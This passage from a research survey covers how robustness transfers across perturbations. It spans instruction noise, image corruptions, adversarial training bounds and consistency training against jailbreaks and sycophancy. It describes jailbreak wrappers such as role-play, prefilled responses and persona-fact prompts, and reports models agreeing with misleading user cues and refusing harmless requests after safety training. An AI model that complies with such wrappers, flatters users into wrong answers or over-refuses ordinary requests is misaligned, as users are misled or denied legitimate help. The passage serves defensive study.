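The untuned models keep more than 90% of their clean scores, so most of their robustness comes from pretraining. Tuning on altered instructions raises scores by 0.1 to 1.4 points over tuning on clean ones, even though the training and test noises are the same. For three of the four models, the gain is no larger than the usual variation between runs. The largest gain, for the bigger Llama model, came with a half-point improvement on clean questions, so only part of it is robustness to noise.

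Tuning on noisy instructions sometimes preserves robustness that tuning on clean ones would remove. On a set of harder reasoning tasks with every instruction altered, the smaller Qwen model scored 54.9% before tuning. It scored 50.6% after tuning on clean instructions and 54.8% after tuning on a set with half of the instructions altered. Comparing only the two tuned models would make augmentation appear to add about four points of robustness that the untuned model already had.

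Some remaining errors aren't failures of robustness. One test question asks which phrase has the correct order of adjectives. Alajrami and colleagues found that the larger Llama model answered correctly when the question had misspellings or lacked function words. It failed when the question had "following" in place of "correct" or was missing "sentence" and "order". A person might fail too, because these changes remove information needed to understand the question.

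The same ambiguity can harm training. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared typos, grammatical errors and wrong labels in the training data of three language models. Wrong labels consistently did the most damage. Adding perturbation types to widen transfer can therefore backfire if some of them change the correct answer.

Code-writing models gain more from noisy training than the models in the MMLU test did. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on programming requests. They altered the requests in nine ways, three each for letters, words and whole sentences. They measured relative degradation, the share of its clean score that a model loses when the requests are altered. A model that solves 50% of tasks with clean requests and 45% with altered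 ones has a relative degradation of 10%.

Fine-tuning on perturbed requests usually lowered relative degradation by about 4 to 6 points. Compared with fine-tuning on clean requests, it also usually lowered accuracy on clean tasks by 1 to 3 points. Liu and colleagues compared single types of perturbation by testing each model only on changes at the level it had trained on. A model trained on typos might be tested on random capitals, but not on synonyms or a change of tense. The design can therefore show transfer between similar types, but not whether training on spelling changes helps with changes in wording.

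An alternative to augmentation is to clean up the prompt before the model processes it. Belinkov and Bisk ran text with natural errors through Google's spell-checker before translating it with Google Translate. The BLEU score rose from 16.7 to 21.4 in French and from 18.6 to 25.0 in German, but fell from 12.3 to 11.2 in Czech, where the checker often had many possible corrections. Even the improved scores were far below those for clean text.

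Language models can now remove noise from their own input, a method called self-denoising. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other defences against letter and word changes in instructions, using Llama 3 and Flan-T5. On average, self-denoising improved performance substantially more than the alternatives, which included combining several outputs and training the model to represent clean and altered instructions alike. This was true whether or not the model had been fine-tuned for self-denoising. Without fine-tuning, the ability to repair an instruction comes from the model's earlier training, so it doesn't depend on the developer's choice of perturbations. However, the experiment covered only letter and word changes, and a model can't restore a missing word if the rest of the instruction gives no clue to it.

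None of these four studies of fine-tuning and instruction noise from 2025 and 2026 trained a large language model on one broad kind of noise, such as misspelling, and tested it on another, such as paraphrase. *RemoteShield*'s gains on Cyrillic look-alikes are the closest recent evidence, but they involve changes to single characters. Ordinary noise may also be too mild for a good test. In Alajrami and colleagues' MMLU test, altering every instruction lowered the clean-tuned models' scores by only 5 to 7 points, so even complete transfer to a new type of noise of similar difficulty could raise their scores by at most that much.

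## Predicting transfer from the similarity of perturbations

In the translation experiments, training on one kind of noise helped with another mainly when the two were alike. This suggests a general rule that augmentation helps with a held-out perturbation to the extent that it resembles one used in training. To test the rule, researchers need a measure of resemblance and many trained models to check that measure against.

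Most of the controlled evidence comes from images, largely for practical reasons. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the label is rarely in doubt, and researchers can vary the strength of the blur. Small image classifiers also take little computation to train from scratch. The largest comparison below used 512 of them, each taking up to an hour on one graphics processor, and the researchers knew exactly which alterations each was trained on.

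Nobody knows which kinds of perturbation a large language model saw in training, and the same is now true of large image models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that a web-scraped training set already contained pictures resembling the noise, blur, weather and compression effects in a standard robustness test.

### A distance between transformations

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) first tested image classifiers on motion blur, which was not one of their training augmentations. Classifiers trained on geometric changes, such as shifts, handled blur much better than a baseline, while those trained on colour changes did no better than the baseline. The training program overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid shifted copies look like blur, so blur was not new to the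 classifiers trained on geometric changes even though it was not a named augmentation.

To measure such resemblances, they represent a transformation t by its average effect on a set of images:

f(t) = average over images x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Here f̂(x) is the list of numbers in the last hidden layer of a separate classifier, trained with only default augmentation. Two transformations are similar if they shift these numbers in similar ways. An augmentation scheme produces many transformations, so the minimal sample distance (MSD) uses only the one nearest to the test corruption:

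MSD = minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

The average covers random versions c of the corruption, and the minimum covers 100,000 sampled augmentations.

Comparing the average augmentation with the average corruption would give a worse prediction. Suppose the corruption is at (10, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space, and a scheme produces transformations at (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally often. The scheme's average is (5, 5), about 7.1 away from the corruption. If only 1% are at (10, 0) and the rest are at (0, 10), the average is about 14 away. The MSD is zero in both cases.

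Mintun and colleagues tested a real version of this example by training networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over a picture. Error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. They attribute this to networks' ability to learn from rare examples, which means that an augmentation scheme only occasionally needs to produce perturbations similar to a corruption.

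For the main test, they trained a classifier of small photographs with each of the 512 subsets of nine basic image edits and compared MSD with error on 15 corruptions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness.

A scheme with more edits tends to come near more corruptions, so variety itself might explain part of the correlation. Mintun and colleagues partly controlled for this in a second experiment. They sorted 100,000 transformations from one broad scheme by their distance from the test corruptions, then trained on equally large subsets of the nearest, the farthest or a random selection. The farthest subset gave about 5 points lower accuracy, while the nearest gave only about 1 point more than the full scheme.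 About 1,000 random transformations were enough to match the full scheme. Developers therefore lose little by spreading augmentation over many dissimilar types, and may gain a lot if one of them is close to a new perturbation.

### Corruptions chosen to be dissimilar

If leading augmentations succeed because they resemble the corruptions in the usual test, they should do worse on corruptions that don't resemble those. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to photographs at five strengths. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They set the strengths so that a classifier trained with default augmentation made about as many errors on the new corruptions as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection method before seeing how any augmentation performed.

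The table gives error rates. The last two columns show how far each method lowered the error relative to the baseline.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, dissimilar set | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation (baseline) | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment: learned combinations of edits | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet: pictures in other visual styles | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
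| AugMix: overlaid random edits | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian: noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian scored equally well on ImageNet-C. On the set of dissimilar corruptions, AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. The five augmentations tested, including these two, lost between 0.7 and 7.3 points. Five models whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as architecture or more data, showed no consistent loss, so the dissimilar corruptions weren't simply harder.

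The remaining gains depend heavily on two of the ten corruptions, a speckled noise and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. Without these two, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for the baseline. AugMix still helps a little, with an error rate of 54.3%.

The speckled noise also shows a weakness in the measure. This noise is similar in concept to impulse noise, and every augmentation reduced errors on it, yet it lies far from ImageNet-C in the feature space. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this may be because one noise adds dark pixels and the other adds bright ones.

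Large models complicate the rule further, since they can do well on distortions that resemble little in their training data. Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other photographs. The distance (FID) between the features of LAION, the web-scraped collection, and those of the test images was about 70 for the new distortions and 40 for ImageNet-C. One large model that had not been trained on any of the six chose the correct category out of 16 for 88.2% of images with a checkerboard of altered brightness, but for only 24.6% of those covered in image patches. Across the six distortions, the best models matched or beat the best human observers. A close training example may therefore be a good reason to expect robustness, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that a broadly trained model will fail.

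### Transfer when an attacker optimises the perturbation

The corruptions above are random, whereas an attacker searches for the most damaging version. Adversarial training runs that search during training and trains the model on the result with its correct label.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained image classifiers in this way and tested them on 32 attacks of five types. Three of the types limit how much the pixels can change. L∞ caps the change to each pixel, L1 caps the sum of the changes, and L2 caps the square root of the sum of their squares. The fourth type alters an image's JPEG encoding, and the fifth, called elastic, warps the image.

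Training on strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all other types. Training on L2 attacks transferred better than training on L∞ attacks, giving slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against everything else.

Testing only weak perturbations can hide a failure to transfer. A follow-up paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), shows that an L2-trained classifier appears to resist elastic warps when they are small but not when they are larger. The paper's benchmark therefore tests each attack at six sizes. The score is a model's total accuracy divided by the best total that training on the same attack could achieve, multiplied by 100. A model with 40% accuracy where training on the attack reaches 80% would score 50.

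The benchmark's unforeseen attacks are L1, elastic, JPEG and three that add optimised fog, snow or striped noise. The sizes in the table are the largest changes used in training, and their units differ between L∞ and L2.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Score on L∞ | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
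| L∞, size 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2, sizes 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the size of the L∞ perturbations in training from 8 to 32 improved the score on L∞ but lowered the mean score on unforeseen attacks by 10 points. A developer who tested only L∞ would have concluded that the model had become safer. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice as much computation as training on L2 alone but added only 0.2 points to the best mean.

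These results only partly fit the similarity rule. L2 training improved scores on elastic warps, snow and striped noise, which do not resemble small pixel changes. It may have made the classifier less sensitive in general, an effect that similarity between perturbations would not predict. Random augmentation can also help against an optimising attacker. For a standard network trained on the full set of ImageNet categories, AugMix raised the mean from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on unaltered images.

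### A bound for an unforeseen attacker

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) proves a theorem that gives conditions under which robustness to a known attacker limits the harm from an unknown one. An attacker is defined as a rule N that lists the allowed versions of each input x, always including x itself. The developer trains against a source attacker S. At test time the model meets a target attacker T, which can do everything S can and more. Each attacker picks the version with the highest loss, and L_S and L_T are the resulting average losses.

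The theorem splits the model into a feature extractor h and a classifier on top. It defines variation as the farthest apart an attacker can push the features of one input, averaged over inputs:

V(h, N) = average over x of the maximum of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, for x₁ and x₂ in N(x)

Let σ be the fastest rate at which the classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the output. Then

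L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

In the proof, the source attacker may leave x unchanged, so the source loss is at least the loss on x. The target attacker replaces x with another allowed version, whose features differ from those of x by at most the variation. If ρ = 1, σ = 2 and the variation is 0.3, the target loss exceeds the source loss by at most 1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

A developer can't measure V(h, T) without knowing T. The theorem therefore needs an expansion function s, an increasing function with s(0) = 0 that guarantees V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor the developer might end up with. If one exists, reducing variation under the known attacker also lowers the ceiling on variation under the unknown one. This leads to variation regularisation, which adds a penalty to adversarial training:

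cost = average of [worst loss under S + λ × largest feature difference under S]

Like the tangent penalty, the added term contains no label, but it covers the attacker's whole range and not just an infinitesimal step.

On small photographs, one classifier trained against L∞ attacks had 2.48% accuracy when the attacker could choose among larger L∞ changes, L2 changes, warping and recolouring. The penalty raised this to 12.59%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. Most of the gain was on warping attacks, and accuracy on L2 attacks fell slightly. A larger network had 27.8% accuracy on a similar set of attacks after training against a broader source attacker, which was limited by a learned measure of how different two images look. Adding the penalty to this training raised accuracy by only a point.

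The requirement that T include all of S's moves matters least, because the proof uses only the fact that both attackers may leave the input unchanged. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement. It bounds the gap between two attacks by the sum of how far each can move the model's outputs from their clean values, plus a term for sampling error. The new attack's contribution to the bound is unknown until someone has seen the attack.

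The prediction depends much more on the expansion function. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove that one exists for certain linear feature extractors when the source allows pixel changes up to some limit and the target also allows changes under another such limit. Both attackers can then move an input in every direction, so features that barely move for one can't move arbitrarily far for the other. Their evidence for neural networks is empirical. Across 315 saved versions of one architecture, target variation stayed below a linear function of source variation, but the attacks were all L∞ or L2.

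Different kinds of text noise easily break this condition. The meanChar translation model has exactly zero variation under scrambling, but its variation is positive if the target attacker can also make typos. An expansion function s must satisfy s(0) = 0, so none can cover a set of models that includes meanChar. The bound based on scrambling therefore gives no guarantee against typos.

The bound can also nearly restate the goal. In most of the experiments h is the whole network, so variation is how much the output changes, and a model whose output hardly changes under an attack loses little to it. The theorem uses the original label for every altered input, so it doesn't apply to a rewording that changes the right answer. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal caution that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

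### Looking for a distance between prompts

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three standard distances between texts. Hamming distance counts substituted tokens, Levenshtein distance also counts insertions and deletions, and semantic distance compares the embeddings of the two texts. Each compares a text with its altered copy, so these distances can show that a typo changes a text less than a role-play frame does, but not whether a role-play frame resembles a cipher.

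One could copy the image method by averaging, over many requests, the change in embedding that a type of wrapping causes. But Mintun and colleagues designed their measure for perturbations that change low-level structure but not content. A role-play frame adds content, and two frames with different stories might shift an embedding in different directions.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of text perturbation in small language models and found that which types had larger effects depended on the measure. When 30% of a text was altered, keyboard typos changed GPT-2's continuation more than random token replacement did (0.80 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), but token replacement made the text itself more surprising to the model (8.57 against 7.19). The patterns were only partly consistent across models. Because the scores measure the size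 of an effect, two types can score the same while affecting the model differently. The study did not test whether training on one type helps with another.

Most distances are symmetric, so they can't reflect that transfer often depends on direction, as it did in the translation scores for swaps and full scrambles. Liu and colleagues also found that code models tuned on altered words coped poorly with altered characters, while several of those tuned on altered characters did well at other levels of noise. MSD can allow for this asymmetry because it measures the distance from an average test corruption to the nearest training sample, so reversing the training and test perturbations changes the result. The learnability score of Zhang and colleagues, which reflects how easily a model learns to recognise a perturbation, predicts how much augmentation with one type helps against that same type,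 but it doesn't compare types.

Results on held-out attacks are hard to interpret without a measure of how far those attacks are from the ones used in training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions. With each of four attack families left out of training in turn, the detector still caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false alarms. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) ran the same kind of test on ten jailbreak methods, using small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Average accuracy on the method left out was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. In *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024), a detector tuned on one way of disguising toxic text scored 83.93% on it and close to 50% on the others.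 The first detector may have learned something general, or its four attack families may be very similar. Measuring the distance between the families would help to decide between these explanations.

### When the tested model judges the similarity

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) provides the closest equivalent for jailbreaks. It derives a direction in a model's internal activations for each type of jailbreak. The directions had positive cosine similarities, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Subtracting one type's direction from the activations while the model ran also reduced the success of other types. However, nearly all the pairs were about equally similar, so the scores are little help in predicting which types will transfer best. The experiment also involved no training on augmented prompts.

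This prediction is circular, because the similarities and the successful transfer both come from the same model's activations. Suppose a developer trains a model on role-play, finds that it also refuses requests written as poems, and then measures that it represents the two alike. The similarity may only reflect that the model now treats them alike, which is the result it was supposed to predict. Li and colleagues have a similar problem when they use low accuracy as one sign that their distortions are far from the training data, because that distance can't then explain the low accuracy. It is reasonable to penalise a model's own outputs during training, as both papers by Dai and colleagues do, but those outputs are a poor basis for predicting the effect of training unless someone records them before that training.

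Mintun and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by computing distances with a separate classifier that never trained on the augmentations under test. This classifier had the same architecture as the tested models, so they repeated the analysis with a different architecture. The correlations were slightly weaker but followed the same pattern, with 10 of the 15 above 0.6.

An independent model may capture less of what matters for jailbreaks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) trained detectors on two families of attack and tested them on a third. Detectors that used embeddings from an unrelated model did worse than those that used the target model's internal activations, which may carry signals from its safety training. A developer could reduce the circularity by computing distances from the target model's activations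 before augmentation, then keeping those distances fixed while training and testing copies on different mixtures of prompts. None of these studies of prompts does that. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a model's similarity to other models, rather than similarity between prompts, to predict how vulnerable it is and which defences to borrow.

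Even a distance that predicts ordinary transfer well could fail against an attacker who knows about it. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers can fool learned measures of image similarity just as they fool classifiers. Their alternative, which needs no pretrained network, scores a change by how far it moves an image towards training examples with a different label. Heavy blur can therefore count as safe while an equally large change towards another category doesn't. Applying this to jailbreaks would require a set of prompts with agreed correct responses and a space in which moving from one prompt towards another makes sense.

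## Training models to ignore the text around a request

The main method for training a model to ignore the text around a request is consistency training, which trains the model to treat a prompt wrapped in other text as it treats the clean prompt. It works like data augmentation, except that the target comes from the model's own handling of the clean prompt instead of a human label. Developers who augment prompts have no established way to measure how similar two wrappers are, so they have to choose wrappers by judgement and then test the result.

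### Copying the model's own answer

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced BCT, the output version of the method, mainly to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when the view is wrong. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to jailbreaks as well. In both problems, the model responds well to a request on its own but badly once someone adds misleading text.

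Irpan, Turner and colleagues explain the steps with a harmless example of sycophancy:

1. Take a clean prompt, "What is 2+2?"
2. Have the model answer it. The model gives "4".
3. Add a misleading cue: "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?"
4. Train the model to give "4" in response to the wrapped prompt.

The loss is the usual one for training a language model on a fixed text:

BCT loss = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

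Here y is the model's answer to the clean prompt before training, yₜ is the t-th token of that answer, and θ is the weights that training adjusts. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.3 when the prompt mentions the expert, the loss is 1.20. If training raises the probability to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05.

The BCT objective is the augmented risk with y in place of the human label, so BCT has the same limits as other augmentation. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to write the answers, so a developer who changes the refusal policy can generate new ones from the updated model.

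### Matching internal activations

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which doesn't use the answer at all. The hidden states that a model computes for each token depend on the text before it, so those for "What is 2+2?" change when the expert's opinion comes first. ACT penalises the change:

ACT loss = average over t and l of ‖h_θ(wrapped; t, l) − h_θ₀(clean; t, l)‖²

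In this formula, h is the vector for token t at layer l, and θ₀ denotes the original weights, so the clean vectors are a fixed target. The average covers all layers and every token in the longest ending the two prompts share, which here is the whole question. A clean vector of (1, 2) and a wrapped vector of (1.5, 2) would contribute 0.25.

Irpan and colleagues applied the loss in activation consistency training (ACT) only to the ending shared by the original and modified prompts, because matching all the tokens made training unstable. A jailbreak that adds text after the request therefore leaves little for ACT to match, though ACT still gave some protection against such jailbreaks.

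The idea was first tested without training, by copying clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read wrapped prompts. This raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations at a single layer raised it to only 65%. ACT, which tries to build the same effect into the weights, reached 64% on this model.

BCT and ACT both assume that the model already responds correctly to the unwrapped request and that the wrapper doesn't change the correct response. They can protect against future jailbreaks only if the training wrappers are also representative of those people write later.

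### Results on jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and wrapped each one by adding role-play, attaching text before or after it, or hiding it in a long list of harmless requests. They paired each wrapped version with the original and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the original and answered the wrapped version, which left 830 to 1,330 training pairs, depending on the model.

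They measured attack success on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. They measured over-refusal on XSTest and part of WildJailbreak, which contain harmless requests that look harmful. The table gives the results for Gemini.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
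| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Responses from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

The average success rate across both sets of attacks fell from 57.5% without training to 38.1% with ACT and 5.7% with BCT. The share of harmless requests answered fell from 93.8% to 88.3% with ACT and 75.5% with BCT. Using both methods together gave about the same results as BCT alone.

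DPO, which trains the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the wrapped one, did about as well as BCT. Fine-tuning on responses from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash is ordinary augmentation with a fixed label. It achieved most of BCT's protection with less over-refusal, with an average attack success rate of 12.6% and 85.1% of harmless requests answered. The main benefit therefore seems to come from training on wrapped prompts with refusals as targets, whichever model wrote the refusals.

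The source of the answers mattered more for sycophancy. Gemini's accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5. With BCT, accuracy fell only to 89.1%.

### Refusing harmless requests

Gemini refused about 6% of the harmless requests in these tests before BCT and about a quarter after it. The requests are deliberately misleading, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The two sets are also small, with 86 and 105 prompts.

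The choice of training pairs probably made over-refusal worse. Every target was a refusal, because the model had refused every clean prompt in the set. A model can fit this data by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, without learning to ignore the wrapper. The fall on WildJailbreak, from 98.1% to 73.1%, fits this explanation, because the benchmark's harmless requests imitate the style of jailbreaks. A model that ignored the wrapper would answer them as readily as the plain requests inside.

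The same principle could be applied to harmless requests by adding wrapped versions of them to the training data, with helpful answers as the targets. Irpan and colleagues expect suitable examples to reduce over-refusal, but they left such data out to compare the methods on their own. They chose each model's training settings by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and some other settings for BCT gave fewer refusals but less protection.

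The effect on answers to harmless requests varied between models. On the largest Gemma 3 model, BCT cut average attack success from 66.0% to 14.7%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 95.1% to 91.2%. ACT left that share unchanged or slightly higher on three of the four Gemma models, but it stopped far fewer attacks than BCT did on the two Gemma 3 models.

Sometimes the text around a request should change the response. Chua and colleagues tested their BCT model on tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes, as an exact quotation might. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Their training had taught the model to disregard a user's wrong suggestions, which usually helps but is a fault when the user wants the error preserved.

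### How much of the protection is transfer

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT on a mixture of jailbreaks, some from the training set and some not, and they don't report separate results for the two groups. The fall from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm therefore doesn't show how well BCT handles new styles of jailbreak.

The overall rate limits how often unseen jailbreaks could have succeeded. About 31 of the 1,068 ClearHarm prompts succeeded against the BCT model. If half of the prompts used unseen jailbreaks, at most 5.8% of those succeeded. If only a tenth did, the rate on unseen jailbreaks could be as high as 29%. Calculating the transfer gain would also require the untrained model's rate on the same prompts.

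WildguardTest provides some indirect evidence, because its prompts already contained jailbreak attempts from another source and so probably included more wrappers that were missing from training. BCT reduced attack success by 82% on WildguardTest and by 96% on ClearHarm. This suggests that much of the protection carried over to new wrappers, but the harmful requests in the two sets also differ, and some of WildguardTest's wrappers may closely resemble those used in training.

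### One misleading cue in training and eight in testing

Chua and colleagues ran a much cleaner test of held-out types, although they used misleading cues in factual questions, not jailbreaks. They trained GPT-3.5 with a single type of cue, in which the user suggests an answer. The suggested answer was chosen at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

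They then tested the model on eight other cues and on question sets missing from training. They measured the biased reasoning rate, which is how often the model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it, minus how often it picks that answer without the cue. For "Are you sure?" and for reordered options, they counted how often the model changed its answer. They also trained a control model on the same amount of data, using its own answers to clean prompts.

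| Cue in the test | Untrained | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An earlier example has a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square marks the wrong option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| An irrelevant fact mentions the wrong option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Earlier examples judge bets by their outcomes | 34% | 33% | 25% |
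| The model must explain a wrong answer already given | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The two options change places | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Chua and colleagues report that BCT lowered the average rate across the eight held-out cues from 43% to 27%, a relative reduction of 37%. The control lowered it to 38%, so adding the cue to training accounted for about 11 percentage points of the reduction. BCT beat the control on every held-out cue except the order of the options.

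A cue's apparent similarity to the training cue is a poor guide to these gains. A wrongly labeled example and a wrong answer already given both state an answer explicitly, as the training cue does, but their gains over the control were 18 and 7 points. The black square, which does not state an answer, had a gain of 13 points. Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern. They suggest that reordered options are difficult because there is no added text for the model to ignore. That prompt also has no clean version, since the options must appear in some order.

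Variety within the single training type improved transfer considerably. The training set used 64 slight paraphrases of the user's suggestion, along with a negated version and different positions in the prompt. With only one version of the suggestion, BCT reduced biased reasoning on the held-out cues by 20% instead of 37%. The control reduced it by 12%, so most of the transfer depended on the varied wording.

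Training the model to ignore a user's opinion did not make its answers more consistent across paraphrases of a question. Chua and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is zero when every paraphrase gets the same answer and 1 bit when two answers are equally common. The entropy was 1.01 bits for the untrained model and 1.10 bits for both the BCT model and the control.

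### Transfer between different threats

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, looked for transfer between less similar problems. After they trained Gemma 3 27B against jailbreaks with BCT, its biased reasoning rate on sycophancy tests fell to 42% of its original value, although the training contained no sycophantic prompts. They suggest that in both cases a confident but misleading context pushes the model to follow the wrong instruction, and that the training teaches a more stable response.

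However, the same training did not reduce jailbreaks. Attack success on ClearHarm was 49% before and 51% after, and BCT also made almost no difference on average across five models. Irpan and colleagues had cut attack success from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same Gemma model. The difference may come from the amount of training, since Gautam and colleagues had only 164 suitable requests for this model and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Still, the fall in sycophancy is hard to attribute to greater resistance to jailbreaks, since that resistance didn't increase.

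The comparison between threats also lacks a control trained only on clean prompts. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, such a control reduced the same kind of sycophancy by 28%. The size of the reduction that Gautam and colleagues report is also uncertain, because their results seem to mix two measures. They list 0.04 as the ratio for a model trained against sycophancy, but their detailed results give 0.039 as its raw rate and imply a ratio of about 0.15.

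Gautam and colleagues' most contested result concerns what they call frustration, in which Gemma's responses begin to resemble distress as a user rejects answer after answer. BCT trained the model to answer calmly in these conversations, and the share of highly distressed responses at the twentieth turn fell to zero on both test sets. In the main text, they report that this training raised attack success on ClearHarm from 0.49 to 0.87. They explain that staying calm and continuing to engage is right when a user rejects an answer but wrong when a user asks for something dangerous. On this account, training against one threat also helps against another that needs the same correction, but makes the model more vulnerable if the other needs the opposite correction.

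Their appendix gives the same two numbers as refusal rates, which would mean that the training made the model much safer. In *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, an earlier account of the experiment, Shah also describes refusals rising from 49% to 87%. The appendix compares BCT with ordinary instruction tuning, which raised refusals to 65%, so the main text has probably confused refusals with successful attacks. In a later summary, Gautam, Shah and colleagues repeat the claim that jailbreak refusal got worse, and acknowledge that they cherry-picked the strongest method for each threat before testing transfer.

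The evidence of harm is clearer for training that matches activations. ACT and two similar methods lowered refusals on ClearHarm from 49% to between 34% and 39%, and they made frustration worse on most measures. Gautam and colleagues point out that most of a long conversation full of rejections has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the loss doesn't specify the calm behaviour the developer wants.

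Activation matching also fails when an attacker supplies the opening words of the model's response. A language model's activations at each token don't depend on later text, so the added words leave the prompt's activations unchanged. The ACT loss is therefore zero from the start, and the model learns nothing. BCT trains on the response, and it reduced the extra compliance caused by these attacks from 52% to zero on one model and from 36% to zero on another.

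### New personas, positions and phrases

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether BCT protects against new wrappers within the same threat. A list of innocuous facts about a notorious person, placed before a question, can lead a model to adopt that person's identity and views. They trained a Gemma model on 200 such prompts about Hitler, using the answers it gave when the facts were removed as targets, and tested it on 44 historical and fictional figures. Before BCT, the model adopted the identities of harmful figures 93% of the time when the prompt contained 32 facts. After BCT it never did so, even for the 43 figures missing from training. Training on Gandhi instead of Hitler worked equally well.

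This is transfer to new content within one type of wrapper. It may also be partly memorisation, because the pool of 19 training questions included all four test questions. About a fifth of the training pairs would therefore have taught the model a safe answer to a test question.

BCT made answers safer when the facts came before the question, but less safe when they came after it. Gautam and colleagues took the model they had trained against frustration and scored its answers for five notorious figures from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers. With the facts before the question, BCT raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5. With the same kind of facts after the question, the score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Ordinary instruction tuning lowered that score to 67.8, so general fine-tuning explains only about a third of the drop. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to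 cooperate with the user and treated facts after the question as an instruction to play a role.

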